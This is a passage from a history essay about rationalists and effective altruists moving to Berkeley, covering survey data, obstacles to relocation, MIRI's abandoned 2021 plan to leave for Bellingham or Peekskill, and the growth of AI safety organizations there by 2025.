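Writers who moved are nearly as visible. Alexander, for example, announced his move to thousands of readers. Researchers and engineers came one or two at a time, usually after receiving a job offer, as Vaniver did in October 2016. MIRI's hiring can account for only about a dozen of them. According to mingyuan, Oliver Habryka moved to the region because MIRI and CFAR were there, and Vaniver possibly did too. The organizations evidently also attracted people they had not hired at the time.

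Programmers were probably the largest group, and probably wrote the least about moving. In 2018, effective altruists had studied computer science more often than any other subject, and more of them worked in technology than in any other field listed. A programmer could move to the Bay Area, take a well-paid job at an ordinary company and go to the community's parties without publishing anything about it, so a history that relies on blog posts will overstate the share of bloggers among those who moved.

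In the 2018 survey, half of all respondents were in their twenties, an age when moving is relatively easy. In the 2020 survey, respondents in the Bay Area were more likely than average to be men and less likely to be students. They were also more likely to work for an effective altruist nonprofit or to be "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. They considered AI risk more important than people in Chicago or outside the main hubs did. People who worried about AI may have moved there, or people who moved there may have learned to worry about AI, and a single survey isn't enough to determine which.

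Between 5 and 8 percent of those in the Bay Area, New York and Boston were the first in their family to go to university, compared with 18 to 20 percent in London, Oxford, Seattle and the places outside the main hubs. People with financial support may have found it easier to risk moving to an expensive city. But the rate for the whole United States was 12 percent, so part of the gap with London and Oxford is a difference between countries.

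### Who stayed away

Immigration law was often the obstacle for people outside the United States. Two of Gaensbauer's friends from Vancouver lived in the Bay Area for several months in 2013, then came home saying how wonderful it was and persuaded others to attend CFAR workshops. Canadians could visit easily, but settling permanently was harder, and for a time many of the Vancouver rationalists were depressed that they could not all go.

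Gaensbauer noticed that university costs had a similar effect. Where governments subsidize graduate study, people tend to stay for it until their mid or late twenties, and by then many have settled there. Someone without a degree or a skill that large companies wanted would struggle to get a visa or health insurance.

Rent also kept out some Americans. One former resident, who had no computer science degree, made good money in many cities but could not make a decent living in Berkeley. In 2020 a couple in Berkeley was considering moving back to the Midwest to be near relatives, because grandparents provide a lot of free child care. They would have preferred a rationalist hub only if other parents there offered similar help.

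Some people didn't want to move. Mowshowitz had apparently told recruiters so in every way he could think of. In 2022 a rationalist in Philadelphia described staying on principle, because ambitious people in other cities deserved to have others like them around. Their favorite example was someone in Minneapolis who has just failed a university entrance exam and needs support from a group nearby. But after too many meetups with people who argued that trying to solve problems was pointless, the Philadelphian had begun to wonder whether staying did any good. A friend who had lived in the Bay Area said that everyone there was working on a project, but that a lot of the projects were "kinda dumb".

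### Gaensbauer's second thoughts

The Philadelphian was replying to *Changes in Community Dynamics*, which Gaensbauer published in July 2022 after noticing that people were reading the 2018 post again. Gaensbauer no longer agreed with much of it. Effective altruists from all over the world were now moving to the Bay Area, and they outnumbered the rationalists who moved there from other American cities. Resentment had faded, and Gaensbauer thought this was because the danger from AI seemed so much more urgent. Gaensbauer thought both communities would ideally be more spread out, but that reorganizing them would take effort away from addressing that danger while companies in the Bay Area were building the most advanced systems.

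Gaensbauer still feared that the hub would drain the local groups its members came from. The Centre for Effective Altruism promoted its grants for local organizers partly by saying that many past recipients had moved on to other organizations in the movement. Good organizers were therefore likely to leave, and if too many left at once, nobody would remain to recruit new ones.

The follow-up is weaker evidence than the original. Gaensbauer had not organized a rationalist group for some years and presented most of this as an impression. The follow-up also wrongly attributes to Mowshowitz the remark that recruitment to Berkeley had been "very aggressive". In the 2018 post, the remark comes from a commenter on Mowshowitz's blog. That commenter, who belonged to another local group, is therefore a second source for a complaint that usually comes from Mowshowitz.

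### MIRI looks for the exit

MIRI considered moving away while other people were still moving to be near it. In late 2020 its main candidates were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire. When mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire.

In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, mingyuan explained why MIRI could not easily leave by itself. MIRI and CFAR shared Anna Salamon, and the LessWrong team relied on CFAR for much of its administration. Employees had partners and friends at other organizations, who had partners and friends of their own, so there was no natural way to divide the community. A rural campus would also offer rationalists nothing except MIRI, so joining would take great commitment and leaving would be frightening.

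By the following spring MIRI was seriously looking for a new location. On 8 May, Bensinger (2021) announced in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that it was moving "with high probability". MIRI wanted at least 20 acres somewhere quiet, where researchers could go for long walks and think, but close enough to a town for restaurants and food delivery. After hundreds of hours of searching, its favorites were properties near Bellingham, a city of 90,000 in Washington State, and Peekskill, a town of 24,000 about an hour by train from New York. Homes in Bellingham cost around 40 percent as much per square foot as homes in Berkeley. Bensinger thought there was an even chance that MIRI would move to one of these areas or somewhere similar. Otherwise it would probably give up on a campus and rent or buy offices in a place like Reno.

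This was nearly the opposite of the 2017 argument for moving to Berkeley. Bensinger did want friends and colleagues nearby, and imagined a chain of rationalist communities along the railway line up the Hudson Valley. But MIRI had not decided how large a local community it needed, and its top priority was good conditions for thinking.

An employee of Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, replied that both places were too far from a major city, which could seriously hamper hiring. People with working partners would be the most likely to turn MIRI down, because their partners would need jobs nearby too. Someone else thought this would matter less if MIRI's staff could live in New York and commute to Peekskill on a mostly empty train.

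On 28 June the board member Blake Borgeson reported that MIRI would stay. The main reason was that MIRI had become less sure of its strategy and did not want to pay for a large move based on a guess about what MIRI would be like in two or five years. Bellingham had also come to seem too isolated and too dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country. Borgeson did not mention the network of friendships that mingyuan had described, though it may well have influenced people.

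MIRI also planned to emphasize its Berkeley office less over the next year and expected some staff to work from other places. It had once required researchers on its most exciting projects to be in Berkeley.

### Berkeley in 2025 and 2026

Organizations kept coming to Berkeley regardless. By the middle of the 2020s it had MIRI, CFAR, the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and newer groups such as Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Redwood set up Constellation, a shared office for people and organizations in the field, and FAR Labs offered another. Lighthaven hosted sessions of MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers, as well as LessOnline, a gathering for rationalist writers and their readers, and a month-long writers' retreat in November 2025. Most of these places are a short distance from the floor that MIRI and CFAR took over in 2013.

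Berkeley rents also rose. In 2017, a private room on Ward Street cost $1,100 a month. In the summer of 2022, a single room within a 15-minute walk of downtown usually cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, and half of a shared bedroom cost $900 to $1,200.

Much of this would probably have happened even if people had not urged each other to move in 2017. The Bay Area is the world's main center of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in San Francisco, Google is to the south, and Stanford and Berkeley train many of the researchers. Anyone founding an AI safety organization would have good reasons to put it in the region, even if no rationalist had ever lived there. Funding was also close by, since Open Philanthropy was in San Francisco.

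These causes explain the choice of Berkeley less well. Many of the safety nonprofits and shared offices ended up there, although San Francisco would have been the natural place if only closeness to the AI companies and the money had mattered. The university is part of the reason, because Stuart Russell's center would have been there anyway. The rest is probably best explained by the rationalists who already had homes and friends in Berkeley, and the people who arrived between 2016 and 2018 helped keep that community large enough to attract others.

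In a few cases the connection is direct. Habryka came for MIRI and CFAR, and the team that grew out of the LessWrong relaunch later opened Lighthaven. If Habryka had not come, someone might have opened a different venue, but it is not clear that it would have been in Berkeley.

The original movers are probably a minority of the community by now. If one in ten left each year, 43 of every 100 people who arrived in 2017 would still have been in Berkeley in 2025. If one in five left, only 17 would have been. The pandemic must have sped up departures for a while. By the summer of 2022, a single office for people working on existential risk had admitted about 140 of them, and training programs were bringing in more from around the world. The organizations lasted better than the households, and when 80,000 Hours left for London in 2019, it made little difference to the town.

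People still advise one another on whether to move to Berkeley. In December 2025 the Boston-area writer who warned against confusing Berkeley with its conferences described a typical disappointment, a composite of several people's experiences. A man has a wonderful weekend at Lighthaven and moves to Berkeley, then discovers that half of his new friends live in Austin, Seattle or New York and the others are busy. He also no longer has Lighthaven's catered lunches, fairy lights and low couches.

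The writer had chosen where to live differently. The people the writer most enjoyed talking to at a gathering in New York lived in Boston, so the writer visited them several times and moved there in November 2019. It seemed an excellent decision even though the pandemic began a few months later. The writer has a stake in the question, because the essay advertises tickets to a rival East Coast event that the writer organizes, but still grants that Berkeley has more rationalists than anywhere else in the world. Berkeley also has plenty of jobs at organizations close to the community, but so does Britain, and New York has openings in forecasting and Boston in AI. Many employers now hire remote workers, which removes one of the better reasons for moving in 2017.
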